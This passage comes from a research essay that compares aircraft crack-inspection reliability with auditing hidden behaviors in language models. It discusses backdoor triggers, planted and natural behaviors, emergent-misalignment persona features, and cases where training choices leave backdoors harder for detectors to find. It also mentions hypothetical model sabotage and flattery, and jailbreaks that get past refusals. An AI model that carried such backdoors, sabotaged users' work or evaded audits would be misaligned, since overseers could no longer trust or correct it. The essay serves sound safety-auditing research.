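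The oracle's inputs were activations from prompts that did not trigger the behavior. The percentages therefore measure how often a trace is readable while the behavior is inactive. An auditor who happened to raise the right subject might do better.

These results don't provide a simple correction. The method that best hid a behavior often changed with the behavior, the tool or the base model. Writing the training data differently also changed detection, even when the behavior and its rate stayed the same. Randomly varying the order of the training data had little effect, but the team checked this only for the cake-baking models, whose behavior the tools rarely found anyway.

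Mixing in unrelated data worked well for Minder and colleagues but was unreliable for Szablewski and colleagues. Across eight comparisons using an activation oracle, it substantially lowered detection in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four. The two teams used different models and behaviors, and only Szablewski and colleagues held behavior rates constant, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflict.

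Their models were also small, with about a billion weights each, and the behaviors were simple. The tools did best when they could compare a model with its original version. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many deployed models have no obvious version to compare with, which would make natural behaviors harder to find than most of these results suggest.

### Does damage to the model hide the behavior?

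Planting a behavior can damage the rest of the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) describe two models with a planted cake-baking behavior. Both showed the behavior about 71% of the time, but in ordinary conversation one replied normally and the other kept repeating itself. The logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into words, found baking terms more often in the model that replied normally.

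Wang and colleagues found the same tendency across 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection. They measured how closely each altered model resembled its original in general knowledge, conversation and step-by-step reasoning, and found that the logit lens worked better on models that were closer to their originals. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched exactly, was 0.76 for knowledge and 0.61 for conversation.

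On this evidence, crude planting makes a behavior harder to find, whereas Minder and colleagues' results suggest it makes a behavior easier to find. Both could be true, because narrow training might leave an obvious trace in the difference between two models while also disrupting the activations that a tool reads from one of them. The net effect would then depend on the tool.

A second experiment gave less consistent results. Wang and colleagues trained models to make medical decisions biased by a patient's sex, age or race, and had an agent audit 163 of them. The Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, revealed more about the bias in race-biased models that kept more of their medical knowledge, but less in sex-biased models that remained better at conversation. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that damage to a model causes the change in detection.

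These medical models also had almost none of the traces that Minder and colleagues had found, even when they were trained without unrelated data. One possible reason is that each bias had only 2,000 training examples, since Minder and colleagues found that smaller training sets left weaker traces.

Researchers can undo some of the damage by moving the altered weights partway back toward the original ones:

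W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Here W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the altered ones. With q = 1 the model keeps its altered weights, and with q = 0 the behavior is gone. In one model biased by age, lowering q to 0.8 left the behavior rate almost unchanged and brought the model's medical accuracy and reasoning closer to the original's. The behavior rate fell below the required level only when q was 0.6 or lower. This removes one objection to planted behaviors, but a detection tool may still respond to them differently than to natural ones.

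### Behaviors that nobody planted

The most direct approach is to test the tools on natural behaviors. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, which finds them in ordinary models. It samples 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly taken from real conversations. A language model then picks out unexpected behavior, such as a case where a model converting a program into another language replaced the user's data with a sine wave. Finally, an agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how each edit changes the rate of the behavior.

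The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. Another language model read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would substantially change how often the behavior occurred. It did this from the text alone, and again with the help of an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. All three tools had helped auditors find planted behaviors, but none improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The researchers also had an AI agent spend a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool, without success.

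The tools did influence the predictions. They sometimes gave useful evidence, such as an association the target model had memorized, but they gave misleading evidence or missed the relevant information often enough to cancel the benefit.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with planted behaviors to what an auditor has to notice. A model trained to keep a secret word may have that word active in a conversation that never mentions it, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. A natural behavior often depends on something already in the prompt, so no concept looks out of place, and the tools rarely identify the cause.

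This evidence is about explaining behaviors and gives no detection rate. The predictor already knew the behavior, whereas an auditor has to find it. A tool that is useless for predicting the effect of an edit could still alert an auditor to something nobody had noticed. The test also excluded steering, because changing the activations would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to predict.

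To see whether tools lead to new ideas, Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an autoencoder to explain a natural behavior. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In all four, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. Four cases are too few to show that the tools add nothing, but they provide no evidence that success on planted behaviors carries over to natural ones.

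### Could auditors build a transfer function?

To adapt the engineers' formula, auditors would need two versions of a test model, one with a natural behavior and one that lacked the behavior until it was planted at the same rate. They could run a tool on both versions and use the difference in results to correct the detection rate for planted behaviors in other models. CHIVE could supply natural behaviors whose rates are already known. None of these studies has made this comparison.

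Even with the data, auditors would have to choose how to correct detection rates. Suppose they treat Szablewski and colleagues' students as a stand-in for natural behaviors. Detection fell from 41.1% to 16.3%, so they could multiply other detection rates by 0.40. A tool that finds 90% of planted behaviors would then be expected to find 36% of natural ones. They could equally well divide the odds of detection by 3.6, the factor by which those odds fell, and expect the same tool to find 71%. With ultrasound, engineers have a physical reason to multiply signal strengths, because a thicker skin weakens every echo by a certain fraction, but auditors have no such reason to prefer either calculation.

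A transfer function also needs a ratio that stays the same across settings. In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, detection was 5 to 55 percentage points lower in students than in directly trained models. An average of these drops could be badly wrong for a new behavior.

The choice of natural behaviors would introduce another error. Engineers can take a retired aircraft apart and find cracks in its fastener holes that every earlier inspection missed. Auditors have no comparable way to list all of a model's behaviors. CHIVE finds only behaviors that show up in sampled replies, and those may leave different traces from behaviors that testing misses.

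Without a transfer function, auditors can still test each tool on behaviors planted in many different ways, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend, and assume the lowest detection rate they measure. This is cautious only if natural behaviors are no harder to find than the hardest planted ones. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviors that enter a model earlier in training to be even harder to find. Their lowest average detection rate for activation oracles was about 5%, for students whose teachers had learned the behavior through changes to the original training data.

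## What could serve as flaw size in a neural network?

A detection rate for cracks always refers to cracks of a stated size. An inspection may find 99% of long cracks and 5% of short ones, so a single rate for all cracks would mean little. Auditors who want comparable rates for hidden behaviors need a quantity to use in place of crack length.

Crack length is a useful measure of flaw size for four reasons. Engineers can measure it independently of the inspection, for example by breaking a specimen open after the trial and examining the crack under a microscope. Longer cracks are usually easier to find. They are also more dangerous, because they are closer to the critical size. Finally, natural cracks have a length just as test cracks do, so engineers can apply the detection rate measured on specimens to an aircraft in service. Misses are tolerable largely because the cracks that inspectors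 are most likely to miss also take the longest to become critical.

| Candidate | Measurable apart from the inspection? | Does detection rise with it? | Does danger rise with it? | Does it apply to natural behaviors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior rate | Yes, once someone knows the behavior and its trigger | Yes for sampling replies, unknown for reading activations | Only among equally harmful behaviors | Yes |
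| Breadth of the trigger | Partly | Yes for random prompts, little evidence for activations | Only among equally harmful behaviors | Yes, but its limits are hard to find |
| Amount of training data behind it | Yes, if planted | Not steadily | No clear link | Rarely, because the source is usually unknown |
| Distance from the original weights | Yes, with the original model | Not steadily | No clear link | Only if a suitable original exists |
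| Complexity of the hidden rule | Yes, if planted | No, it falls | No clear link | Only after someone has worked out the rule |
| Harm if it acts | By judgment | No known link | Yes, by definition | Yes |

No candidate meets all four conditions. Behavior rate comes closest, and for one kind of inspection it gives an exact POD curve.

### Counting occurrences in sampled replies

The behavior rate is the share of responses to a fixed set of prompts in which a model shows the behavior. Suppose the rate is r and an auditor sends n prompts of the same kind, taking one reply to each. A single reply is free of the behavior with probability 1 − r, so all n are free of it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the behavior at least once is therefore

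POD(r) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a behavior appears in one reply in 10,000, the probability of seeing it at least once is 63% with 10,000 prompts and 95% with about 30,000. The counterpart of a90, the rate at which POD reaches 90%, is about 2.3/n, where n is the number of prompts. With 10,000 prompts, that is 2.3 occurrences per 10,000 replies. Inspectors can calculate this curve without building specimens.

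The formula assumes that the auditor recognizes the behavior whenever it appears. If a grader notices it only half the time, r/2 replaces r, and the auditor needs twice as many prompts. A grader that wrongly flags one normal reply in 10,000 will raise at least one false alarm in 63% of tests of models without the behavior, so someone has to check what it flags.

How recognizable a flaw is can matter more for detection than how often it appears. The medical models that Wang and colleagues audited all showed their planted bias often enough to pass a set threshold, but some biases were much easier to find by questioning, with race the easiest and age the hardest. In biased answers, the models' written reasoning openly used the patient's race in 79% of cases, sex in 44% and age in 9%. Across all the models, the auditing agent's success by questioning alone correlated strongly with how often the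 reasoning mentioned the bias (a rank correlation of 0.79).

A single average rate also conceals differences between prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each prompt its own probability pᵢ of producing the behavior. The chance of at least one occurrence is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose two behaviors each have an average rate of one in 100,000. The first has that probability after every prompt. The second always occurs after one prompt in 100,000 and never after the others. An auditor who takes 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of seeing the first behavior but only a 1% chance of seeing the second. Sending 100,000 different prompts once each would give a 63% chance for both.

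The second behavior in this example has a narrow trigger. Its average rate is the share of prompts that contain the trigger multiplied by the rate when the trigger is present, so auditors could treat the trigger's breadth as a separate measure of size. But they may not know how broad a trigger is, even when they planted it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger in the prompt sets off. One model learned to stop refusing requests when prompts contained phrases such as "President Biden" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden". Phrases naming Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, on up to 97% of prompts, although the training included none of them. The trigger had widened from one politician to prominent US politicians in general.

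Jones and colleagues also tried to predict behaviors too rare to appear in a test. A model assigns a probability to every possible reply, so they could calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer even when the model did not give it. They converted each prompt's probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

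Forecasts of misuse that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That margin is wide, but a count of zero occurrences would give the auditor much less information. The method assumes that prompts in use come from the same population as the test prompts. If no test prompt comes near the trigger, the scores contain no sign of it.

### Equal rates can leave unequal traces

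The sampling formula depends only on what appears in the replies, whereas a tool that reads activations relies on the trace a behavior leaves inside the network. This trace can be strong even when the behavior is rare or absent.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives an example from OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A sparse autoencoder had a direction that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each, with different proportions of bad ones, and measured this "toxic persona" direction:

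| Share of bad examples | Toxic persona direction | Misbehavior in sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Clearly more active | 0% |
| 25% for health advice, 75% for code | More active | Above 0% |

A score of 0% in a limited test doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, but the direction's activity was a sign of a possible problem that didn't show up in the sampled replies. The direction was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems and that likewise scored 0% on the test of general misbehavior.

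A simplified calculation shows how bad replies can stay rare despite a large internal change. Suppose a reply is bad with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is a number the network computes. Before training, m is −18, and about one reply in 66 million is bad. If training raises m by 9, the rate becomes about one in 8,100, and if it raises m by 18, the rate becomes 50%. The first change is half as large as the second, but it leaves bad replies about 4,000 times rarer.

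In this example the trace still grows with the rate, so rate might work as flaw size for a single behavior planted in one way. It does not work across planting methods, since Szablewski and colleagues found large differences in detection between models with nearly equal rates. They matched the rates within each family of models but did not vary them. The families with higher rates were easier to read, but their behaviors also concerned different subjects, and either difference could explain the result.

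Szablewski and colleagues suggest training each family at several matched rates. For example, researchers could train models to mention submarines in 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of replies on military topics. Changing the rate requires changing something else, such as the number of training examples, so researchers should reach each rate in at least two ways. They would keep the behavior equally rare on other topics and give every model to the same investigator, along with unaltered models to measure false calls.

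Each audit would also need repeating. In a different test of rule-finding, Wang and colleagues ran the same tool five times on one model, and the accuracy of the recovered rule ranged from 47% to 87%.

The rate could serve as flaw size for that tool if detection rose with it for every planting method, and if models with equal rates gave similar results regardless of method. If only the first condition held, auditors would need a separate curve for each method and could not tell which curve applied to a natural behavior. The experiment would also need many behaviors before anyone could generalize from it, because five versions of the submarine model cover only one behavior at five sizes.

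### A rare behavior can be the worst one

A rare behavior can still be dangerous. Suppose a model flatters users in one reply in ten and sabotages their work in one in 10 million. An auditor needs 22 prompts for a 90% chance of seeing the flattery, but even 10,000 prompts give only a 0.1% chance of seeing the sabotage. Jones and colleagues note that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At one billion, the sabotage would happen about 100 times a day.

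Harm is therefore a poor substitute for crack length, but it could help set the critical size. Engineers similarly allow only a small crack in a part whose failure would destroy the aircraft, but a larger one in a part with a backup. Auditors could decide how often a behavior of a given severity may occur and then test whether its rate is below that limit.

The limit for severe behaviors would be too low to test directly. Showing with 95% confidence that a behavior occurs less than once in N replies takes about 3N test replies without an occurrence. A developer who expects a billion replies and cannot accept even one act of sabotage would need about three billion test replies without sabotage. Forecasts such as those of Jones and colleagues require fewer test replies, but they rely on the straight line continuing far beyond the data.

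### More training does not always make a behavior easier to find

More training should leave a larger mark, so the amount of training behind a behavior seems a natural candidate for flaw size. Minder and colleagues found weaker traces after training on fewer examples, but Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that detection can fall at both the low and high ends of the training range.

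They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model used to classify texts. In the default version, 3% of the training examples contained the trigger and a false label, and training stopped once the trigger worked on 70% of inputs. A lighter version altered only 0.5% of the examples and halved the learning rate, but stopped at the same point. A heavier version also altered 3%, but trained at five times the default learning rate for 200 passes through the data.

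Three detectors, three kinds of trigger and two sets of texts gave 18 comparisons. Light training made the backdoor harder to detect than default training did in 12 of them, and heavy training also did so in 12. In one case, changing the training intensity reduced a detector's success from 100% to zero.

Yan and colleagues traced the failures to how the detectors work. Two of them search for the trigger by changing an input text step by step to reduce a measure of error. After light training, the error at the true trigger was still about 5.0, compared with 0.6 in the default version, so a search could reach the trigger without identifying it. After heavy training, the error was nearly flat except very close to the trigger, so the search had no slope to follow. The third detector had been trained on the weights of other altered models. Heavy training moved the weights much farther from the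 original than in any of those examples, and the detector misclassified them.

The study covers one small model and an older type of task, so the numbers may not carry over to chatbots. But a detection curve that rises and then falls would undermine the use of a90/95. An airline can plan around a 2 mm limit because it expects to find larger cracks at least as easily. If heavier training can hide a behavior, we can't assume that a detection rate measured at moderate training intensity holds at higher intensities.

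The third detector's failure also counts against using distance from the original weights as flaw size. This distance is easy to control with Wang and colleagues' method, which moves altered weights partway back toward the original ones. If q is the share of the alteration that remains, a model with q = 0.5 is half as far from the original as the fully altered model. The calculation takes little compute when researchers have stored the alteration as a separate small addition to the weights, because they only need to scale that addition by q.

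Lowering q from 1 to 0.8 reduces the distance, but the age-biased model showed its bias about as often at both settings. Researchers can therefore run a tool at both to learn whether distance affects detection when the behavior rate barely changes. However, distance alone is a poor measure of danger. Harmless training in French could move the weights farther than a dangerous bias does, and swapping two interchangeable units inside a network changes the weights without changing any replies.

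### Complicated rules are harder to find

A hidden rule, unlike a crack, is harder to find when it is larger. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. One set of models was given ten facts about a car, such as its price and year, and decided whether to buy it. Each rule used one to four of these facts. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, wrote down a rule, and used it to predict the model's other decisions.

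The table gives the results for models that had not learned to explain their decisions. The middle column adds relevance patching, a white-box tool that estimates how much each fact contributed to a decision.

| Facts in the rule | Correct predictions with relevance patching | Correct predictions from the ten decisions alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 83.9% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 64.5% |
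| 4 | 60.8% | 57.2% |

The split between the two answers ranged from 40/60 to 60/40, so always giving the more common answer would be right 50 to 60% of the time. With four facts, the investigator hardly did better than that, mostly because there were too few examples. A four-fact rule in this experiment has 16 branches, and ten decisions can cover at most ten of them.

The trace remained. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well the investigator named the facts in the rule, and relevance patching's lead on this score grew from 6 percentage points for one-fact rules to 23 for four-fact rules. Complexity therefore seems to measure how hard a behavior is to describe rather than how strong a signal it gives.

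Even for planted rules, the number of facts is a crude measure of flaw size. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the car-buying models and found that some rules were simpler than they looked, because several branches led to the same answer. For half of the two-fact rules, a one-fact rule gave the same answers on all 100 test cars. One three-fact rule amounted to "buy if the car is used", and all nine methods recovered it perfectly. The accuracy of the best one-fact substitute was a better measure. Its rank correlations with the methods' success ranged from 0.46 to 0.78.

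If size meant simplicity instead of complexity, detection would rise with size but danger would not. "Always approve payments to this account" is a very simple rule. For natural behaviors, auditors also couldn't measure a rule's size until they had discovered the rule, and by then the inspection would be finished.

### Behaviors spread over many small parts

All the candidates so far treat a behavior as one flaw, but a behavior may arise from many small contributions, much as a row of short cracks can weaken a fuselage before they link up. The length of the longest crack then understates the damage, and the strongest single trace in a network could likewise lead auditors to underestimate the behavior.

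Hughes and colleagues looked for spread-out behaviors by pruning, which means removing parts of a network. They expected backdoors to occupy fewer parts than general abilities and therefore to disappear first. They removed half of the network's attention heads, which move information between tokens, or half of another type of component. The success rate of a backdoor against refusals fell from 21% to 10% or 7%, and the score on a general-knowledge test fell from 58% to about 44%. Guessing would score 25%, so the models kept nearly 60% of their margin over guessing and between a third and a half of the backdoor's success rate. The backdoor weakened more than general knowledge, as expected, but the difference was not large.

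A second backdoor, which made replies strongly negative in tone, behaved differently. The same 50% pruning reduced its success from 46% to 26%, roughly in line with the drop in general knowledge. At 90%, general knowledge fell to chance, but the backdoor's measured success rose to between 61% and 81%. This rise may not be real, because a language model classified the tone and may have mislabeled the output of a badly damaged network as negative. The results at 50% are better evidence that this behavior was spread about as widely as general ability.

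*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning shifted 7 to 27% of a sparse autoencoder's directions, but that a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total shift. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies ten directions that strongly control misaligned behavior, several of them linked to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona direction increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, though strengthening a sarcasm direction could produce such errors. No altered model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single direction.

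Other evidence points to one shared cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which separately trained models converged on nearly the same direction. Both findings can be true, because one direction in the activations may be a mixture of many directions in an autoencoder. Whether a behavior looks concentrated or spread out would then depend partly on the tool used to examine it.

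Measuring a flaw by its largest part can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a behavior needs a total push of 20 units, and that the reading along each direction varies randomly between models with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If one direction supplies the whole push, its reading is 20 standard deviations above normal and easy to detect. If 100 directions supply 0.2 units each, the behavior is just as strong, but each reading shifts by only 0.2 standard deviations, too little to stand out. With the alarm threshold set at 3 standard deviations above normal, at least one of the 100 readings would raise an alarm in about 23% of such models, compared with 13% of models without the behavior.

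Adding the 100 readings works better. The total is 20 units above normal and, if the random variations are independent, its standard deviation is 10. Only about 2% of sound models would have a total that high. But an auditor has to know which 100 directions to include in the total, out of a set that numbered 2.1 million in the GPT-4o study. Steering could also miss the behavior, since removing one direction would take away only 1% of the push.

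For such behaviors, the combined effect of the parts would be a better measure of size than the largest part, just as the metal left between holes is a better guide to the condition of a cracked joint than its longest crack. An inspector can see the row of rivets and knows which cracks to count together, but auditors would first have to find out which parts of the network act together.

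## Can an inspection find a flaw that nobody has described?

A POD curve applies only to the kind of flaw used in the trial. Before the trial, engineers specify the flaw's type, location and orientation, such as fatigue cracks running lengthwise from rivet holes in the upper skin of a joint. The nuclear industry records this in a formal defect specification. An inspection may also reveal other flaws, but the trial doesn't measure how often it would detect them.

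Suppose a procedure finds 90% of the cracks in the declared place, but one crack in five starts somewhere that nobody inspects. The procedure then finds 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, of all cracks. Testing more specimens makes the 90% more certain but doesn't help find the cracks that start elsewhere. Engineers also can't easily estimate the share of those cracks in advance, because they don't expect them.

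### The uninspected rivets on Southwest Flight 812

On April 1, 2011, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737-300 was climbing through 34,000 feet when a strip of fuselage skin about 60 inches long and 8 inches wide tore open above the wing. The crew landed at Yuma, Arizona, and two people had minor injuries. NTSB (2013) found fatigue cracks at 54 of the 58 rivet holes along the tear. The cracks had started in the lower skin of a lap joint, on a surface that was not visible from inside or outside the aircraft.

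Factory workers had installed the panel above the tear badly. They had drilled most of the holes in the lower row out of line, and many rivets did not fill their holes. Investigators calculated from the ridges on the longest crack that it had grown for 38,261 flights. The aircraft had made 39,786 flights, so the crack began after about 1,500, early in the aircraft's service.

*NTSB*, an Associated Press report (Christie, 2011), quotes board member Robert Sumwalt on why nobody had looked for such cracks. Airlines were required to do only visual inspections of this type of 737, because testing and analysis had not indicated a need for more. A visual inspection could not reveal cracks on a hidden surface.

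The FAA already required eddy-current inspections of the same row of rivets on other 737s. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 737–200, –200C, –300, –400, and –500 Series Airplanes* (2002) covered production numbers 292 to 2565, and most of those aircraft did not need the inspection until about 50,000 flights. The Southwest aircraft was number 2799, outside that range, and had made fewer than 40,000 flights. Boeing had redesigned the joint in 1993, and NDTV's *Boeing says it didn't expect cracks in 737s so soon* reports that the company had planned no inspections of it before 60,000 flights. That plan was for a properly made joint, just as the F-111's fatigue test used a sound airframe.

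Once inspectors used eddy current in the right place, it revealed cracks at nine more rivet holes in the skin ahead of the tear, according to AIN's *NTSB Sheds More Light on Southwest Scare* (2011). Four days after the accident, the FAA ordered airlines to inspect these joints every 500 flights (FAA, 2011). Several other 737s turned out to have between one and five small cracks. The agency later expanded the inspection area, after the manufacturer determined that these rivet holes were subject to widespread fatigue damage.

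A POD curve for the cracks that caused Aloha's fuselage roof to tear off would not have applied here. Those cracks were in the upper skin of the joint, as were the cracks in the test panels for Spencer's hangar trials. Common procedures reliably found 1.3 mm cracks in those trials, but the same reliability can't be assumed for cracks in the sheet underneath, where eddy currents are weaker.

### How much does the auditor already know?

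How hard a hidden behavior is to find in a neural network depends heavily on whether the auditor already knows the behavior and its trigger:

| What the auditor knows | What the auditor has to do | Similar task in an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior and its trigger | Measure how often the trigger works | Inspect a named row of rivets for cracks |
| The behavior but not its trigger | Search for the trigger | Search the whole fuselage for one kind of crack |
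| Neither | Notice that something is wrong and work out what | Look for any defect anywhere |

An auditor who knows both the trigger and the behavior it causes needs only a few prompts to find the flaw. If the trigger works half the time, five prompts that contain it have a 97% chance of producing the behavior at least once.

If the auditor doesn't know the trigger, the number of candidates to test grows very fast with the trigger's length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000 triggers of one token and 2.5 billion of two. Testing every single-token trigger on 150 prompts would take 7.5 million replies, which is feasible. Testing every pair would take 375 billion, which is too many, so the auditor needs some way to narrow the search.

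### Searching for the trigger of a known behavior

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen to test this middle case. It has about 800 models with planted backdoors, based on six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. When the trigger appears, some stop refusing harmful requests, some label harmful prompts as safe, and others become negative in tone. For each design, the team also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

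The defender in ToxScreen has the model's weights and knows which behavior to guard against, but doesn't have the training data, the trigger or a trusted version of the model, and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

The simplest search was the most successful. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the feared behavior. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In one Llama model trained to drop its refusals, the trigger worked on 97% of prompts and ranked first.

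In this search, the team added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. A real defender would have neither advantage, so the experiment measured only whether a trigger stands out once somebody tries it. A random list of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 would include a given token only 16% of the time. A defender could try the whole vocabulary with about six times as much computation, but that would still cover only single tokens. One of ToxScreen's triggers is a phrase that gives the year as 2027, which would be on the list only if somebody thought to add it.

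Even with this help, the trigger did not rank first in half the combinations. Some of the backdoors may have worked too poorly to stand out. In other models, almost anything set off the behavior. In a Qwen model trained to misjudge harmful prompts, 97% of the random tokens also made it answer "safe", so the trigger's first place meant little. In another Qwen model, which dropped its refusals, the trigger ranked 345th.

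Three more sophisticated searches never found a trigger. Like two of the detectors that Yan and colleagues tested, they change an input step by step, in this case to make the bad behavior more likely. One looked for five tokens that would make a reply begin with "Sure, here is". They kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get past a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. A jailbreak produces the behavior being searched for as well as the trigger does, and is evidently easier to find.

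Hughes and colleagues then looked for a way to tell planted triggers from jailbreaks. For a model that should refuse, they measured how strongly the refusal signal in its activations depends on the input and the weights together. Triggers reduced this measure more than jailbreaks did, apparently because triggers bypass the usual refusal mechanism. Keeping only candidates that cut the measure to 80% or less of its normal value removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper gives the threshold as 70% in its methods and 80% in its results, so the filter needs a test on new models with the threshold fixed beforehand.

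No method found every backdoor. In one kind, the model wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he was the subject, so there was no trigger phrase. Trying random tokens does not reveal this behavior, but an auditor who already suspected it could just ask about him.

The team suggests that auditors can also watch for side effects. Some altered models scored up to 10% higher or lower than their clean counterparts on the TruthfulQA benchmark. But the defender in ToxScreen has no clean counterpart to compare with, so it is unclear how useful this check would be.

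### Reading the trigger from changes in the weights

A defender who does have the original model can look for the trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, starts from the idea that a network trained to react to a word must have changed in the places where it first processes that word. For each token *k*, Khilar calculates

s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

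Here ΔW is the change in one of the network's weight matrices, and x(k) is the activation that the original model feeds into that matrix when it processes the token. A large result means that training greatly changed the network's response to this token.

By itself this ranking is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model affects some tokens more than others. Khilar ranked all the tokens for two unrelated clean models, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a group of clean models:

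z(k) = (s(k) − average of clean scores) / standard deviation of clean scores

For example, suppose "the" scores 9.0, with a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while "ledger" scores 3.0, with a clean average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. "The" has the higher raw score, but its z is only 0.5, compared with 5 for "ledger". In one of Khilar's models, the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with users' wrong answers about capital cities, and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

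The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of the original. The clean versions don't have to be trained for the same task. The auditor doesn't need the training data, examples of backdoored models or any knowledge of the behavior.

Khilar fixed the main rules in advance and then tested the method on new triggers. The method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 models whose makers had done nothing to avoid detection. However, these models had only six different trigger phrases, each trained into two or three models. If we count phrases instead of models, six detections out of six give a 95% lower bound of 61% on the detection rate. A version of the method adjusted for differences in training made no false calls on six clean models, which is consistent with a false-call rate as high as 39%.

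The models were also small, with fewer than a billion weights, and the task was artificial. Khilar found that restoring all the inspected weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time. The method therefore detects a trace of the trigger rather than the backdoor's mechanism, and other ways of training may not leave the same trace.

Khilar cites a method that runs the suspect model. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Another method, a network trained to read weights, recovered none of 100 triggers.

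Khilar's method doesn't require a description of the behavior, but it still has a declared flaw type, which is a fixed phrase that the model learned to recognize in training. It reports only alphabetic tokens of at least three letters, so it would miss a trigger made of digits. It might also miss a behavior with no trigger phrase, such as gradually becoming more enthusiastic during a conversation.

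### Estimating what two audits both missed

When auditors know neither the behavior nor the trigger, as in AuditBench's open-ended search, they can't tell from a list of findings how much they missed. They can estimate it by comparing two independent audits of the same model.

Suppose one audit finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second audit found 6 of the first audit's 12 flaws, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. Since it found 10, there should be about 20 altogether:

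total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two lists contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws out of an estimated 20, so about four remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The calculation also estimates each audit's detection rate, here 60% and 50%, without anyone needing to know the true number of flaws.

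With such small numbers, the estimate is rough. It would have been 24 if the audits had shared five flaws, and about 17 if they had shared seven. False alarms also distort the estimate. If three of the first audit's 12 findings were false and the other audit did not repeat them, the corrected estimate would be 9 × 10 / 6, or 15.

Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. The model might have 30 flaws, 10 of which neither audit can find because neither tries the right kind of prompt. If the audits find 60% and 50% of the other 20, they will again typically report 12 and 10 flaws, with 6 in common. The estimate is still 20, which implies that four flaws remain undiscovered, when in fact 14 do. The lists would look the same if there were 1,000 more flaws that neither audit could find.

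If two teams had inspected the Flight 812 aircraft under the requirements then in force, neither would have used eddy current on the lower row of rivets, where the cracks were. Their lists might have matched perfectly, and the calculation would then have estimated that they had missed no cracks.

The estimate is also too low if some flaws are merely harder to find for both audits. Let p₁ and p₂ be the audits' average detection rates, and let c be the covariance of the two rates across flaws, which is positive when the same flaws tend to be hard for both. With N flaws in total, the estimate is then approximately

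N p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + c)

Say a model has 20 easy flaws, which each of two audits finds 80% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each audit finds about 18 flaws, and about 13 of those are found by both. The estimated total is 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25, but the true total is 40. The auditors together find 23 flaws, so they would conclude that they had missed two instead of 17.

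The estimate will instead be too high if one auditor concentrates on politics and the other on programming, because the two will share few findings.

Software engineers have used this method to estimate how many faults remain after several people inspect the same document or program. In 2000, Lionel Briand, Khaled El Emam and colleagues compared different versions of it using data from real inspections. With too few inspectors, none of the versions was accurate enough, and they could substantially underestimate the number of faults. The team recommended a version that allows some faults to be harder to find than others, together with a formula called the jackknife. In its simplest form, the formula is

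total = D + f(k − 1)/k

D is the number of different flaws found, f is the number that only one inspector found, and k is the number of inspectors. In the example with 40 flaws, two audits would give an estimate of about 28, and four would give about 32. The estimate is still too low with four audits because many of the hard flaws remain unfound.

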